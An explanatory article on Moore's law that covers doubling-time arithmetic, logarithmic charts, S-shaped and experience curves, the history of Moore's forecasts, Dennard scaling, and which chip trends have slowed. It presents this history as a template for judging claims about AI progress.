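# Moore's law and the growth of computing, storage and networks as a template for judging AI progress

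## What does it mean for a technology to grow exponentially?

Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electronic switch controlled by voltage, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that holds many transistors and their wiring. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) describes the law as an observed long-term trend, not a law of nature. The trend still held for more than fifty years, and the capacity of disks and network links also grew rapidly over that time, at different rates.

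Several measures of artificial intelligence (AI) have grown by a fairly steady factor for some years, and many people read them as the next Moore's law. The best known concern language models, programs that learn the patterns in a vast body of text and then produce text or computer code on request. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They also estimate each model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Judging whether computing's long record is a useful guide to AI's short one requires a little arithmetic and some care with the word "progress".

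### Growth factor and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor in each period of equal length. If it gains 50% a year, its yearly growth factor g is 1.5, and from a starting value x₀ it reaches x₀ × g^t after t years. Linear growth adds the same amount each year, as when a wage rises by $1,000 every year. A wage that rises by 3% every year grows exponentially. Exponential growth can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" often means "fast". Savings at 2% annual interest grow exponentially and take 35 years to double.

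The doubling time T is the same rate in another unit. It is the number of years for which g^T = 2, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

T = ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. For growth of 50% a year this is 0.693 / 0.405, or about 1.7 years. The formula also runs backwards, as g = 2^(1/T). A doubling every two years therefore means a yearly factor of 1.41, or 41% a year, and not the 50% that one gets by halving 100%, because the second year's growth works on a larger base than the first year's. Bankers use a shortcut, 70 divided by the percentage, which does well at 7% (ten years, against a true 10.2) and badly at the rates common in computing: at 50% it gives 1.4 years.

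| Growth per year | Yearly growth factor | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 7.3 years | 2.6-fold |
| 41% | 1.41 | 2 years | 32-fold |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.7 years | 58-fold |
| 100% | 2 | 1 year | 1,024-fold |
| 300% | 4 | 6 months | about 1 million-fold |

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in outcome. A quantity that doubles every two years doubles five times in ten years, growing by a factor of 32. If it doubles every year, it grows by a factor of 1,024 over the same period. Moore projected yearly doubling in 1965 and later slowed that pace, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Anyone who quotes a doubling time without saying how precisely they know it leaves out how much the outcome could vary.

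Two measurements are enough to compute an average doubling time. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* puts the average microprocessor at 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021. That is growth by a factor of about 25 million, or 24.6 doublings in fifty years, which gives an average of 2.03 years per doubling. A trend that grew quickly for twenty-five years and then slowly could have the same two endpoints, so showing that growth was steady requires the intermediate points as well.

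Each doubling also adds slightly more than all the growth before it. Going from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 adds 7, and the next step, to 16, adds 8. On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve therefore seems to have started rising steeply only recently, whatever year the chart ends.

Prices can also fall exponentially. Price-performance is how much computing, storage or transmission one unit of money buys. If it grows by 25% a year, the price of a fixed amount falls by 20% a year, since 1/1.25 is 0.8. Both figures describe the same trend, and writers who want to impress readers tend to cite the larger one.

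### The logarithmic axis

Charts of technological growth usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal factors. The step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100, or from a million to ten million. If x = x₀ × g^t, then

log x = log x₀ + t × log g

and this is the equation of a straight line whose slope is log g. Exponential growth thus appears as a straight line, and the steeper the line, the shorter the doubling time. If the line bends downwards, the growth rate is falling, even where the quantity still gains more each year than the year before. Take a series that goes 100, 200, 360, 576. Its yearly gains are rising (100, 160, 216) while its growth factors are shrinking (2, 1.8, 1.6). An ordinary chart of these numbers shows acceleration; a logarithmic chart shows a slowdown. Both are correct, and people who argue about whether something is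 "speeding up" are quite often looking at different axes.

A logarithmic axis keeps the early history of the chip readable. With a doubling every two years, any value more than ten years old is less than a thirtieth of the latest one, so on an ordinary chart most of that history would look like a flat line along the bottom. But the straight line on a logarithmic chart is also persuasive for reasons that have little to do with evidence, since anyone can extend it with a ruler and read off a value for 2040. The axis also makes misses look small. On a chart 16 centimetres high that runs from a thousand transistors to a hundred billion, a chip with half the expected number sits only 6 millimetres below the line, though it is two years behind schedule.

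In 1917 the American economist Irving Fisher, an early enthusiast for the logarithmic scale, wrote, "When one is once accustomed to it, it never misleads." *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), an article on a London School of Economics blog, disagrees with him and claims that even specialised scientists do not get used to it. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, researchers showed people the number of COVID-19 deaths on either a logarithmic or an ordinary scale. People who saw the logarithmic version had a less accurate picture of how the pandemic had developed and made worse predictions of its course. They also preferred different policies, although the data were the same. The study concerned an epidemic over weeks rather than a technology over decades, and logarithmic scales are still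 useful for data that span many powers of ten. But the finding is a reason to translate a line on such a chart back into factors and years before drawing conclusions from it.

### Curves that level off, and curves that follow production

Forecasters also use curves other than exponentials. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies that extend past trends into the future. Those studies use several growth curves, including exponential laws, S-shaped curves and experience curves. They note that the success of such a forecast depends on choosing a suitable curve.

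The most common S-shaped curve is the logistic curve. It is nearly exponential at first, is steepest at half its ceiling, and then levels off. Its formula is

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

in which L is the ceiling, the level that the curve approaches and never passes; t₀ is the moment of fastest growth; and k is the growth rate at the outset. What the ceiling stands for depends on the subject. In *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies* (2023), which fits the curve to counts of patents, it is the total number of patents that a technology will ever accumulate. At t₀ the curve has covered exactly half the distance, as *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) sets out for the spread of ideas.

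Why the curve has this shape is easier to see from the rule that generates it. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write the rule as

y′ = k × (1 − y/L) × y

where y′ is the growth per unit of time. Without the bracket this would be exponential growth, since the gain would be proportional to what is already there. The bracket is a brake. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the brake hardly acts. At half the ceiling it has cut the growth rate in half, and near the ceiling it leaves almost nothing.

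Suppose that the share of households with some new device follows such a curve, with a ceiling of 100% and an early pace of one doubling a year. Starting from 3%, the yearly figures are 3, 6, 11, 20, 33, 50, 66, 80, 89 and 94. The growth factor is 1.94 in the first year, 1.5 in the year before the midpoint and 1.06 in the last year of the series. Percentage growth falls from the start, while the gain in percentage points keeps rising until the middle. A pure exponential from the same 3% would have reached 96% after five years and 192% after six, which is impossible. The ceiling is often harder to know in advance than it is here, and Sandberg and colleagues show that early data carry a lot of information about the growth rate k but very little about the ceiling L.

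Under the experience curve, or Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, rather than with each fixed period of time. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives solar panels as the standard example, with a price that fell by about 20% each time the world's cumulative installed capacity doubled. If production grows exponentially, an experience curve and a steady fall over time lead to the same forecast and are hard to tell apart from the data. The forecasts differ when production slows down, because the experience curve then predicts a slower fall in cost and a time-based trend does not.

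### Four things called progress

All of these curves need a quantity on the vertical axis, and with computers there is more than one candidate. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, complains that people have lumped the doubling of components, of speeds and of technology adoptions together as "Moore's Law", although Moore's own rule covers only the components on a chip. For a comparison with AI it helps to separate four things:

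- the capacity of the best product, such as the number of transistors on the most advanced chip;
- the price of a given capacity, which is price-performance turned upside down;
- the total amount in use, in all the machines that people own and run;
- usefulness, meaning what people can do with the machines that they could not do before, or could do only with more trouble.

The largest amount of storage available in a phone and the amount a dollar buys can grow at different rates. Storage is measured in gigabytes. A gigabyte is a billion bytes, and each byte is eight bits, which are zeros or ones. In an invented example, the largest phone on sale holds 64 gigabytes, and this maximum doubles every two years. After six years it is 512 gigabytes, an eightfold gain. Meanwhile, the storage a dollar buys grows by 25% a year, or by a factor of 3.8 over the six years. The storage in the new top phone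 therefore costs about twice as much as the storage in the old one. Part of the eightfold gain came from better technology, and the rest came from buyers' willingness to pay more.

If ordinary buyers keep spending the same amount on storage, the average phone's capacity grows by 25% a year. If the number of phones also grows by 5% a year, the world's total phone storage grows by about 31% a year, or fivefold over the six years. So far there are three exponential curves with different doubling times: 2 years for the best phone, 3.1 years for price-performance and about 2.5 years for total storage.

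Usefulness is harder to chart. An owner who takes 2,000 photos a year, at four million bytes each, needs eight years to fill the old 64-gigabyte phone, and will probably have replaced it by then. The new one would last her 64 years. The eightfold gain is worth almost nothing to her, but it may be worth the whole price of the phone to someone who shoots long films in high resolution. No common unit measures its usefulness to both of them. Our World in Data similarly argues that users have no interest in the number of transistors on a chip as such, only in how it affects the speed and cost of computing.

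The same distinctions apply to AI, where one can separately measure the best model's score on a benchmark, the price of getting a given score from any model, the total amount of AI in use, and what people accomplish with it. Training compute is a fifth quantity, an input to a model as silicon and factory time are inputs to a chip. A developer can double it by spending twice as much money, even if a dollar buys no more compute than before, and the doubling alone does not determine how much more the resulting model can do.

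## What did Moore's law measure?

Moore's law began as a claim about manufacturing cost. In 1965 Gordon Moore was running the research laboratories of Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chip maker, when the trade magazine *Electronics* asked him to forecast the next ten years of the components business. Integrated circuits were only a few years old, and many customers still preferred to buy separate transistors and design the circuits themselves. Moore argued in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that putting ever more components on one piece of silicon would become the cheap way to make electronics. The word "law" does not appear in the article (Microprocessor Report, 2004). Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, coined the name later.

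### The cheapest number of components

Chip makers process silicon in thin round slices, or wafers, and cut each wafer into many chips. A component is a transistor or a simpler part around it, such as a resistor. Processing a given area of silicon and packaging the finished chip cost roughly the same however many components the chip holds, so each component on a ten-component chip costs little more than a tenth of what it would cost alone. But each added component is one more thing that a defect can ruin, which lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. Beyond some point the yield falls faster than the number of components rises, and the cost per component goes up again.

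To find the lowest cost per component in an invented example, suppose a chip costs $1 to make, whether or not it works, and each component has a 2% chance of ruining the whole chip. A chip with N components then works with probability 0.98^N, so each component on a working chip costs an average of 1 / (N × 0.98^N) dollars.

| Components per chip | Yield | Cost per working component |
|---|---|---|
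| 10 | 82% | 12.2 cents |
| 25 | 60% | 6.6 cents |
| 50 | 36% | 5.5 cents |
| 100 | 13% | 7.5 cents |
| 200 | 1.8% | 28.4 cents |

When the risk p per component is small, the cost is lowest at about 1/p components, which is 50 here. If engineers halve the risk, this number doubles to about 100, and the lowest cost halves to about 2.7 cents. The whole curve moves down and to the right, as Moore saw happening at Fairchild.

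Many people in the industry thought the yields of integrated circuits would be hopeless. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that only 10 to 20% of single transistors came out good, and critics multiplied these odds together. With a 20% chance for each of eight transistors, one circuit in about 390,000 would work. That calculation wrongly treats the eight failures as independent. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, many defects are scattered at random like splashes of paint, and one splash can ruin two neighbours, so two transistors side by side run about the same risk as one alone.

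Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at about ten components per chip in 1962 and 50 in 1965. He expected this number to reach about 1,000 in 1970, when each component would cost a tenth of what it did in 1965, and 65,000 in 1975. His original forecast therefore covered both a rising component count and a falling cost per component, but the popular version of the law includes only the rising count.

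Moore's forecast did not depend on smaller transistors. He calculated that with the spacing already in use, two thousandths of an inch, a square inch could hold 250,000 components, so a chip with 65,000 would need about a quarter of a square inch. He saw no fundamental obstacle to high yields, which required only engineering work that someone thought was worth the cost.

### Five points on a graph

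Moore's evidence for yearly doubling was thin, consisting of five data points. According to the Computer History Museum, he first drew a line through them in an internal Fairchild paper. The earliest point was the company's first planar transistor, from 1959, which was a single component and not an integrated circuit. The latest, plotted at 1965, was a chip with about sixty components that Fairchild had in its laboratory but not yet on sale. Going from one component to about sixty in six years takes 5.9 doublings, or nearly one a year. Moore plotted the number of components in powers of two and extended the line from 2^6 in 1965 to 2^16, or 65,536, in 1975.

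Microprocessor Report complains that the figures in Moore's text are inconsistent. Fifty components, doubling yearly, would become 1,600 by 1970 and 51,200 by 1975, but Moore gave 1,000 and 65,000. Starting from the 64 on his graph instead of the 50 in the text removes the 1975 mismatch but widens the 1970 one, because the line passes through 2,048 that year. Moore said repeatedly that he had not expected the extrapolation to be precise.

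The axis was supposed to show the number of components at the minimum cost per component, but the points on it were actual devices. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) explained that he had expected the two to be close. Cost per component rises so steeply beyond the minimum, he had reasoned, that the most complex circuit of any year could not be much more complex than the cheapest one per component. This is a fair but rough approximation. In the invented example above, a chip with twice the cheapest number of components costs only 37% more per component, and some buyers would gladly pay that. From the start, the line therefore represented both the complexity that minimized cost per component and the highest complexity that a maker could sell.

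### Sixteen doublings in three parts

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, looked at how closely the industry had followed his projection. The most complex chip in his new data was a 16,384-bit charge-coupled device (CCD) memory, which stores bits as small packets of electric charge and passes them along a row of electrodes. Yearly doubling from one transistor in 1959 required about 65,000-fold growth by 1975. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) split this growth into three factors.

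The area of the most complex chips had increased about 20-fold, because fewer defects per unit of area made bigger chips affordable.

Lines on chips had narrowed from about 25 micrometres in the first integrated circuits, of 1961, to 5 micrometres in the 1975 memory. If everything on a chip shrinks to a fifth of its width and length, it takes up a twenty-fifth of the area. Moore fitted a straight line on a logarithmic axis to the data for the whole period and got a gain of about 32-fold.

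Together these two factors give 20 × 32 = 640. Dividing 65,000 by 640 leaves about 100, which Moore credited to "circuit and device cleverness". Designers had reduced the dead space isolating components from each other and the room taken up by wiring. They had also shrunk the components towards the smallest size the lines allowed.

Because the factors multiply, the total number of doublings is the sum of the doublings in each factor. The number of doublings in a factor is its base-2 logarithm. The same method works for any product of several quantities, such as the training compute of AI models.

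| Factor, 1959–1975 | Growth | Doublings | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chip area | 20-fold | 4.3 | 27% |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 5.0 | 31% |
| Circuit and device cleverness | 100-fold | 6.6 | 42% |
| Together | about 65,000-fold | 16 | 100% |

Cleverness was the largest of the three factors, and it was about to run out. Once components lie edge to edge, a designer cannot pack them any closer, and the CCD memory had nearly reached that point. Moore allowed for at most another factor of four from cleverness, or two more doublings. He saw no such limit near for chip area or line width. If only those two continued, 16 years would bring 9.3 doublings instead of 16, or one every 1.7 years. Moore gave the figure as two years. He later explained that a close look at his graph gave "more like 60 percent" as the share of progress from those two factors, but he had treated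 it as half because he did not trust the data that far. Half of 16 doublings is eight, or one every two years.

His caution was justified, since the third factor is only what remains after the other two. The 65,000 figure was the growth expected from yearly doubling. By Moore's 1995 count, the CCD memory had 32,000 components, one doubling fewer, which reduces the remainder from 100-fold to 50-fold.

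### A forecast that came out right by a detour

Moore projected that yearly doubling would continue until about 1980, when the slope would change. Intel had almost finished a CCD memory with four times the capacity and was working on another with four times as much again. He thought these would keep the industry on the old line for a while.

Then engineers found that memory chips were losing bits at random. Alpha particles from the packaging material were knocking out the stored charge, and CCDs were especially sensitive to them. Intel never brought the larger CCD memories to market, and the slope changed immediately, not after the five years Moore had allowed. His projection therefore included 2.5 doublings too many and was too high by a factor of almost six from 1980 onwards.

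The new slope held up well, but Moore had inferred it from the packing density of a kind of memory that soon vanished from the market. The Computer History Museum gives another reason for the slower rate, which is that the newer data included more microprocessors, and these pack components less densely than memories do. Moore's own argument in 1975 relied only on cleverness. When he checked the record twenty years later, he found that the actual slope had stayed very close to the product of chip area and line width, and so was somewhat steeper than doubling every two years. He concluded that he would have forecast better if he had believed his own calculation and known less about what was in the laboratory.

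### One name, several laws

By then the quantity under the name had changed more than once.

| Version | What it counts | Chips behind it | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Components per circuit at the lowest cost per component | Five early Fairchild devices | 1 year |
| 1975 | Components on the most complex circuits | The densest circuits of the day, with a CCD memory at the top | 1 year until about 1980, then 2 years |
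| 1995 | Transistors per chip | Standard computer memories and microprocessors | Somewhat under 2 years |
| Popular version | Performance of a processor | Intel's microprocessors | 18 months |

Moore's choice of chips helped keep the line straight. His 1975 graph has no points between 1965 and 1968. He explained in 1979 that he could hardly find a product from those years that came near the limit of possible complexity. Leaving out simpler chips makes sense in a graph of what factories could make. But when Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph in Science in 1977, the caption no longer specified "complex" circuits, so readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth in chips generally.

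Moore's 1965 prediction of yearly doubling held for ten years at most. He openly replaced it with a slower rate and gave his reasons, but people then credited the old forecast with the new one's success. It is therefore misleading to say that the 1965 prediction came true for half a century. Transistor counts did grow roughly exponentially over the whole period, which is remarkable, but no single rule fixed in advance predicted that growth throughout.

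In 1995 Moore said that the term had come to cover almost anything in his industry that makes a straight line on logarithmic paper, and that he hesitated to review its origins for fear of restricting the definition. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* traces how the term spread from the optimal cost of making chips to processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* recounts how, in September 2022, the chief executives of Nvidia and Intel disagreed about whether the law still held, with Jensen Huang of Nvidia calling it dead and Pat Gelsinger of Intel calling it alive and well. Fortune (2024) sides with Huang, arguing that the number of transistors on a chip no longer doubles every two years.

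### Where the 18 months came from

The best-known doubling time, 18 months, refers to processor performance rather than the number of transistors. At the fiftieth-anniversary meeting of the International Solid-State Circuits Conference, Moore insisted that he had only ever said one year and two years. He attributed the 18-month figure to his Intel colleague Dave House. As Moore recalled, House reasoned that the number of transistors doubled every two years while each transistor also became faster, so performance had to grow more quickly than the count.

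If performance is simply the number of transistors times their speed, which is a crude assumption, House's doubling every 18 months would require transistors to get about 12% faster each year. Performance would have to grow by two thirds of a doubling a year. Growth in the number of transistors accounts for half a doubling, and the remaining sixth has to come from speed. Moore's own plot of Intel processors since 1971 showed performance growing by about 50% a year, or doubling about every 20 months, which is close to House's figure.

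Reports soon confused the two quantities. eWeek's account of that talk had House claiming that the number of transistors doubles every 18 months, and moved Moore's revision from 1975 to 1985. Microprocessor Report instead attributes the 18-month figure to people splitting the difference between 12 and 24 months. Moore's account deserves more weight because he knew House and could explain the reasoning. However, in an interview recorded in Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, he said of the transistor count itself, "For a while we were doubling every 18 months." That is at least compatible with the 1.7 years that his two surviving factors imply.

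How much depends on the choice of version? Microprocessor Report started from 50 components in 1965 and ran each one forward to 2004:

- doubling every 12 months gives 27.4 trillion transistors;
- doubling every 18 months gives 3.3 billion;
- doubling every 24 months gives 37 million.

Intel's Pentium M, an ordinary laptop processor, had 170 million transistors at the time, and the largest Itanium 2, a server processor that cost $4,226, had 592 million. The magazine judged the 24-month curve "just about right" for an economical chip, but nobody had proposed doubling every two years from 1965. A fairer test of the 1975 revision starts with the 32,000 components of that year's most complex chip and doubles them every two years, which gives about 740 million for 2004. The Itanium 2 had about 80% of that number, and the Pentium M had about 23%. How good the forecast looks depends on whether it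 is tested on the most complex chip or an affordable one, and Moore's two papers support different choices.

### What the count leaves out

Moore's graph never showed clock speed, the number of steps a processor performs per second. For a long time clock speed rose along with the transistor count because of the physics of small transistors. Moore had noted in 1965 that smaller structures could run faster at the same power per unit of area, a relationship that later became known as Dennard scaling. It stopped holding around 2006, while the transistor count kept growing.

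Transistor counts are an even less direct measure of how fast programs run. A processor with two identical cores, each able to run a program on its own, needs roughly twice the transistors of a processor with one core, but a program that consists of a single sequence of steps runs no faster on it. Speed can also rise without more transistors. Intel's 486 processor carried out about 20 million instructions per second when it appeared in 1989, and a version from 1991 managed 41 million with the same number of transistors. Much of the Itanium's large transistor count was in cache, fast memory on the chip itself. Transistors in the cache count the same on Moore's graph as those that do arithmetic. Cache often speeds up programs, but by an amount that depends on the program.

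Moore's law also did not measure value to users. Moore's 1965 article predicted home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment as consequences of cheap components, but he did not measure them. His curves showed manufacturing cost, which differed from the price customers paid. In the early years Noyce offered integrated circuits for less than the separate parts would have cost the customer, and for considerably less than Fairchild spent making them.

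### Does a bigger chip count?

Judging whether the industry is keeping to Moore's law requires deciding what counts towards it. Larger chips are the easier case. They count by Moore's accounting, since he credited area with 4.3 of the sixteen doublings, and his 1965 forecast required no finer lines. Chips have kept growing since. The Chip Letter compares Intel's 8080 processor of 1975, at 20 square millimetres, with Apple's M1 Max, at 425. That is another 4.4 doublings, over more than forty years instead of sixteen.

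Under the 1965 definition, however, a larger chip qualifies only if it is the cheapest way to buy components. In the invented example, a manufacturer could have set a record by selling chips with 200 components at five times the lowest cost per component, but the cheapest number of components per chip would have stayed at 50. Growth in area also lowers the cost per component less than the other two factors do. Moore observed in 2006 that finished silicon had sold for roughly a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business. At a steady price per area, a chip of twice the size holds twice the components and costs twice as much, so the cost per component doesn't change. In 1965 a larger chip still saved money, because the package cost far more than the silicon inside it and that expense was spread over more components. The saving shrinks as silicon becomes a larger part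 of the total cost.

It is harder to judge whether several chips in one package should count as one, and Moore's article supports both answers. He defined integrated electronics broadly, as technologies that supply electronic functions to the user "as irreducible units", and he included methods for assembling individual components. A sealed package with four chips inside fits that description. But he forecast 65,000 components on a single silicon chip, and he described building large systems from smaller functions, "separately packaged and interconnected", as an alternative that might be cheaper.

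The invented example suggests why it might. A working chip with 200 components costs about $57, because so few chips of that size work. Four working chips with 50 components each cost about $11 in total, before the expense of testing and joining them. If the manufacturer can join them cheaply, the customer gets 200 components at a much lower price. In that sense the package serves the purpose Moore had in mind in 1965. Yet the cost per component is still lowest at 50 components per chip, and chip area, line width and cleverness have not improved. The stricter reading is better for judging a trend, because it keeps the unit fixed. If the early points on a graph are single chips and the later ones are packages of four, the change of unit alone adds two doublings, or four years of progress at the pace of 1975.

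## Why did chip progress last for decades, and which parts of it have slowed?

For about thirty years, a smaller transistor was better in nearly every way. Engineers could fit more transistors on a chip, run them faster and still keep the chip cool. Customers bought the better chips, and the revenue paid for the next, costlier round of shrinking. Since about 2000, these gains have slowed or stopped at different times.

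### What a smaller transistor gained

IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out the rule for shrinking transistors in 1974. If engineers shrink every length in a transistor by a factor k and lower the supply voltage V by the same factor, the electric field inside it stays the same, because the field is voltage divided by distance. The small transistor therefore behaves like the large one.

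The gate, the electrode that switches the transistor on and off, stores charge. Its capacitance C is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulation under it. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so C falls by k. The current I through the transistor falls by k as well. The time t needed for switching is the charge that has to move, C × V, divided by the current:

t = C × V / I, which changes by (1/k × 1/k) / (1/k) = 1/k

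The transistor can therefore switch k times as often. Each switch takes an energy of about C × V², and the power P is this energy times the number of switches per second, f:

P = f × C × V², which changes by k × 1/k × 1/k² = 1/k²

Under Dennard scaling, shrinking a transistor's lengths by a factor of k cuts both its power and its area by k², so power per unit of area stays the same. With k = 1.4, each length shrinks by about 30%, twice as many transistors fit on the same silicon, each runs 40% faster, and the chip gets no hotter. The economist Kenneth Flamm (2021) points out in *Measuring Moore's Law* that the extra speed also made existing software run faster. Customers did not have to rewrite anything to benefit.

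### A shared timetable

A chip factory depends on machines, materials and design software from many other firms, and a new generation of transistors, which the industry calls a node, cannot be used until all of these are ready. A classic node cut the width of the smallest feature by 30%, which halved the area of a transistor. Processing a given area of silicon became only slightly more expensive over the long run, because manufacturers periodically moved to larger wafers. Each node therefore roughly halved the cost of a transistor.

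Nodes arrived roughly every three years from the 1970s to the mid-1990s, according to Flamm. In the early 1990s Sematech, a research consortium of American chip makers, sponsored a shared roadmap to bring out new nodes faster. The roadmap grew into the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which also covered suppliers abroad. Nodes then came every two years. Halving the cost every two years instead of every three means it falls by 29% a year instead of 21%.

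Moore's forecast had become a plan, and the industry could help make it come true by following it. A toolmaker that expected a new node in two years had good reason to finish its machine by then, and a chip maker that missed the date had to assume that its rivals would meet it. The faster pace after the roadmap is fair evidence that coordination worked, but competition alone could have produced some of the acceleration. Flamm calculates that Intel was three years behind the memory makers in 1991. Intel adopted a two-year cycle to close the gap, and caught up in 1997.

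The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis think a self-fulfilling plan is too weak an explanation for chip progress. Car makers could publish a roadmap to 1,600 miles per gallon, but they would not reach it, because there is no engineering path to such a car.

### Chips, systems and customers

Denning and Lewis argue that computing needed exponential growth at three levels, any one of which could have held back the others.

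Unlike most machines, a chip consists of a huge number of copies of a few simple parts, and it can do more when those parts are made smaller. If engineers make each part 30% narrower and shorter, they can fit twice as many in the same area, which can carry out twice as many steps of a calculation.

The second level is the whole computer. A faster chip is wasted if the memory, cooling or connections cannot keep up, so engineers have to find and remove each bottleneck. They did this well enough that the fastest computers became about a trillion times faster between 1965 and 2015. Their speed doubled every 1.25 years, much faster than the transistor count did, because builders also put many more processors into each machine.

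The third level is adoption. Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, is the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. If the price of a chip stays the same, sales must also double for the next factory to pay for itself. Denning and Lewis attribute the growth in sales to imitation. Each user shows others what the machine is good for, so the number of users follows a logistic curve until the market is full. Manufacturers kept selling more by finding new markets, such as personal computers and later phones.

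Rock's law, that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, is only a rough rule. A new Samsung factory cost about $14 billion in 2015, so the rule would predict $56 billion by 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* puts the most advanced factories at $20–30 billion. Few firms can afford even that. GlobalFoundries, which makes chips for other companies, stopped developing its next node in August 2018, leaving only Samsung, Intel and Taiwan's TSMC making the most advanced chips. Its chief executive explained that most of its customers had no plans to use the new node, Flamm reports. If fewer customers want the newest chips, each has to pay a larger share of the factory's cost.

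Individual manufacturing methods also reach their limits. In Denning and Lewis's account, each method follows its own S-shaped curve, and firms switch to the next method when the old one flattens. The chip industry's history fits this account quite well. When the insulation under the gate became so thin that it leaked, manufacturers changed its material. When transistors became too short to switch off cleanly, manufacturers replaced the flat channel that carries the current with an upright fin, which the gate can control from three sides. The newest transistors use thin sheets as channels, with the gate surrounding each one. Many S-curves in a row can look like one long exponential curve on a logarithmic chart.

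But this account explains past progress better than it predicts future progress. It explains what firms do when another method is available, but not why there should always be one, or why the next should be as good as the last. Denning and Lewis nevertheless expected exponential growth to continue for decades.

### Eighteen times the research

The steady doubling also needed more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats the growth rate of chip density as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing semiconductor firms' research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. It finds that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate stayed about the same, productivity by this measure fell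 to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. Research effort therefore grew by about 7% a year over some four decades, doubling every ten years.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder" in an earlier draft, which put the increase in researchers at 25-fold. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first. Doing that with only 25 times as many researchers seems impressive. If productivity means density added per researcher, it rose more than a millionfold.

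The objection is right that constant exponential growth is an odd thing to expect by default. But effort per doubling is a better measure of how long a trend can last, because each further point on the straight line takes one more doubling. The chip industry could keep its line straight as long as research budgets grew too, and a forecaster who looks only at the line will miss that dependence.

### Which parts slowed, and when

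Whether Moore's law has ended depends on which quantity people mean. The table gives approximate doubling times before and after each slowdown, or halving times for cost.

| Quantity | Earlier pace | Later pace | When it slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 2.2 years | Almost no growth | 2003–04 |
| Speed of a single program | 1.5 years | 4.4 years | From 2000, in steps |
| Computations per joule | 1.57 years | 2.6 years | Around 2000 |
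| Transistors per unit of area | 2–3 years | 9–10 years at TSMC | During the 2010s |
| Cost per transistor | 2–3 years | Disputed | Around 2012 |

**Clock speed.** Dennard scaling failed because it requires a lower voltage at every node, and the voltage could not keep falling as transistors shrank. A transistor switches on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. If engineers lower the supply voltage, they have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor with a low threshold leaks current even when it is off, and the leakage heats the chip.

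By the power formula, a shrunken transistor uses as much power as its larger predecessor if the voltage stays the same and the clock runs k times faster. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the power per unit of area doubles with every node. Around 2003–04, desktop processors reached the limit of affordable cooling.

Clock speeds rose from about 5 million steps per second (5 MHz) in the IBM PC of 1981 to about 2 billion (2 GHz) in 2000, a 400-fold increase. Intel's fastest processors later stayed at around 4 GHz for well over a decade. At the earlier rate, clock speeds would have reached 800 GHz by 2019. IBM reached 5.5 GHz in 2012 with special cooling, but its next processors were slower.

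Users noticed how fast their programs ran. Flamm analysed Intel desktop processors' scores on standard test programs, run one at a time. On everyday tasks such as processing code or compressing video, speed grew by 58% a year in 1995–2000, by 33% in 2000–2004 and by 17% in 2005–2016. The first drop came before clock speeds stalled, so heat cannot explain all of the slowdown. The second drop is harder to date because the test programs changed in 2006. On the older set, Intel's processors were still improving by 32% a year between 2005 and early 2007, so part of the fall to 17% may reflect the new programs. There is little doubt about the overall slowdown, since growth on the new set stayed near 17% a year for ten years.

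**Energy.** Jonathan Koomey, a researcher on the energy use of computers, collected data on machines from 1946 to 2009 and found that computations per joule doubled every 1.57 years, a trend known as Koomey's law. Dennard scaling explains a rate of about this size for the decades of shrinking transistors. The energy of one switch, C × V², falls by k³, or a factor of 2.8 per node. If each computation took the same number of switches, computations per joule would double every 1.3 years with a new node every two years, and every two years with a new node every three.

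In 2016 Koomey and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data and found that efficiency had doubled about every 2.6 years since 2000. At that rate it grows 14-fold in a decade, compared with 83-fold at the earlier rate. Some products improved much faster. For example, the chip maker AMD improved the efficiency of its mobile processors by a factor of 31.7 between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years. Koomey checked the figures and credited better design and optimisation, so efficiency can still rise quickly for a while when a firm makes it the goal.

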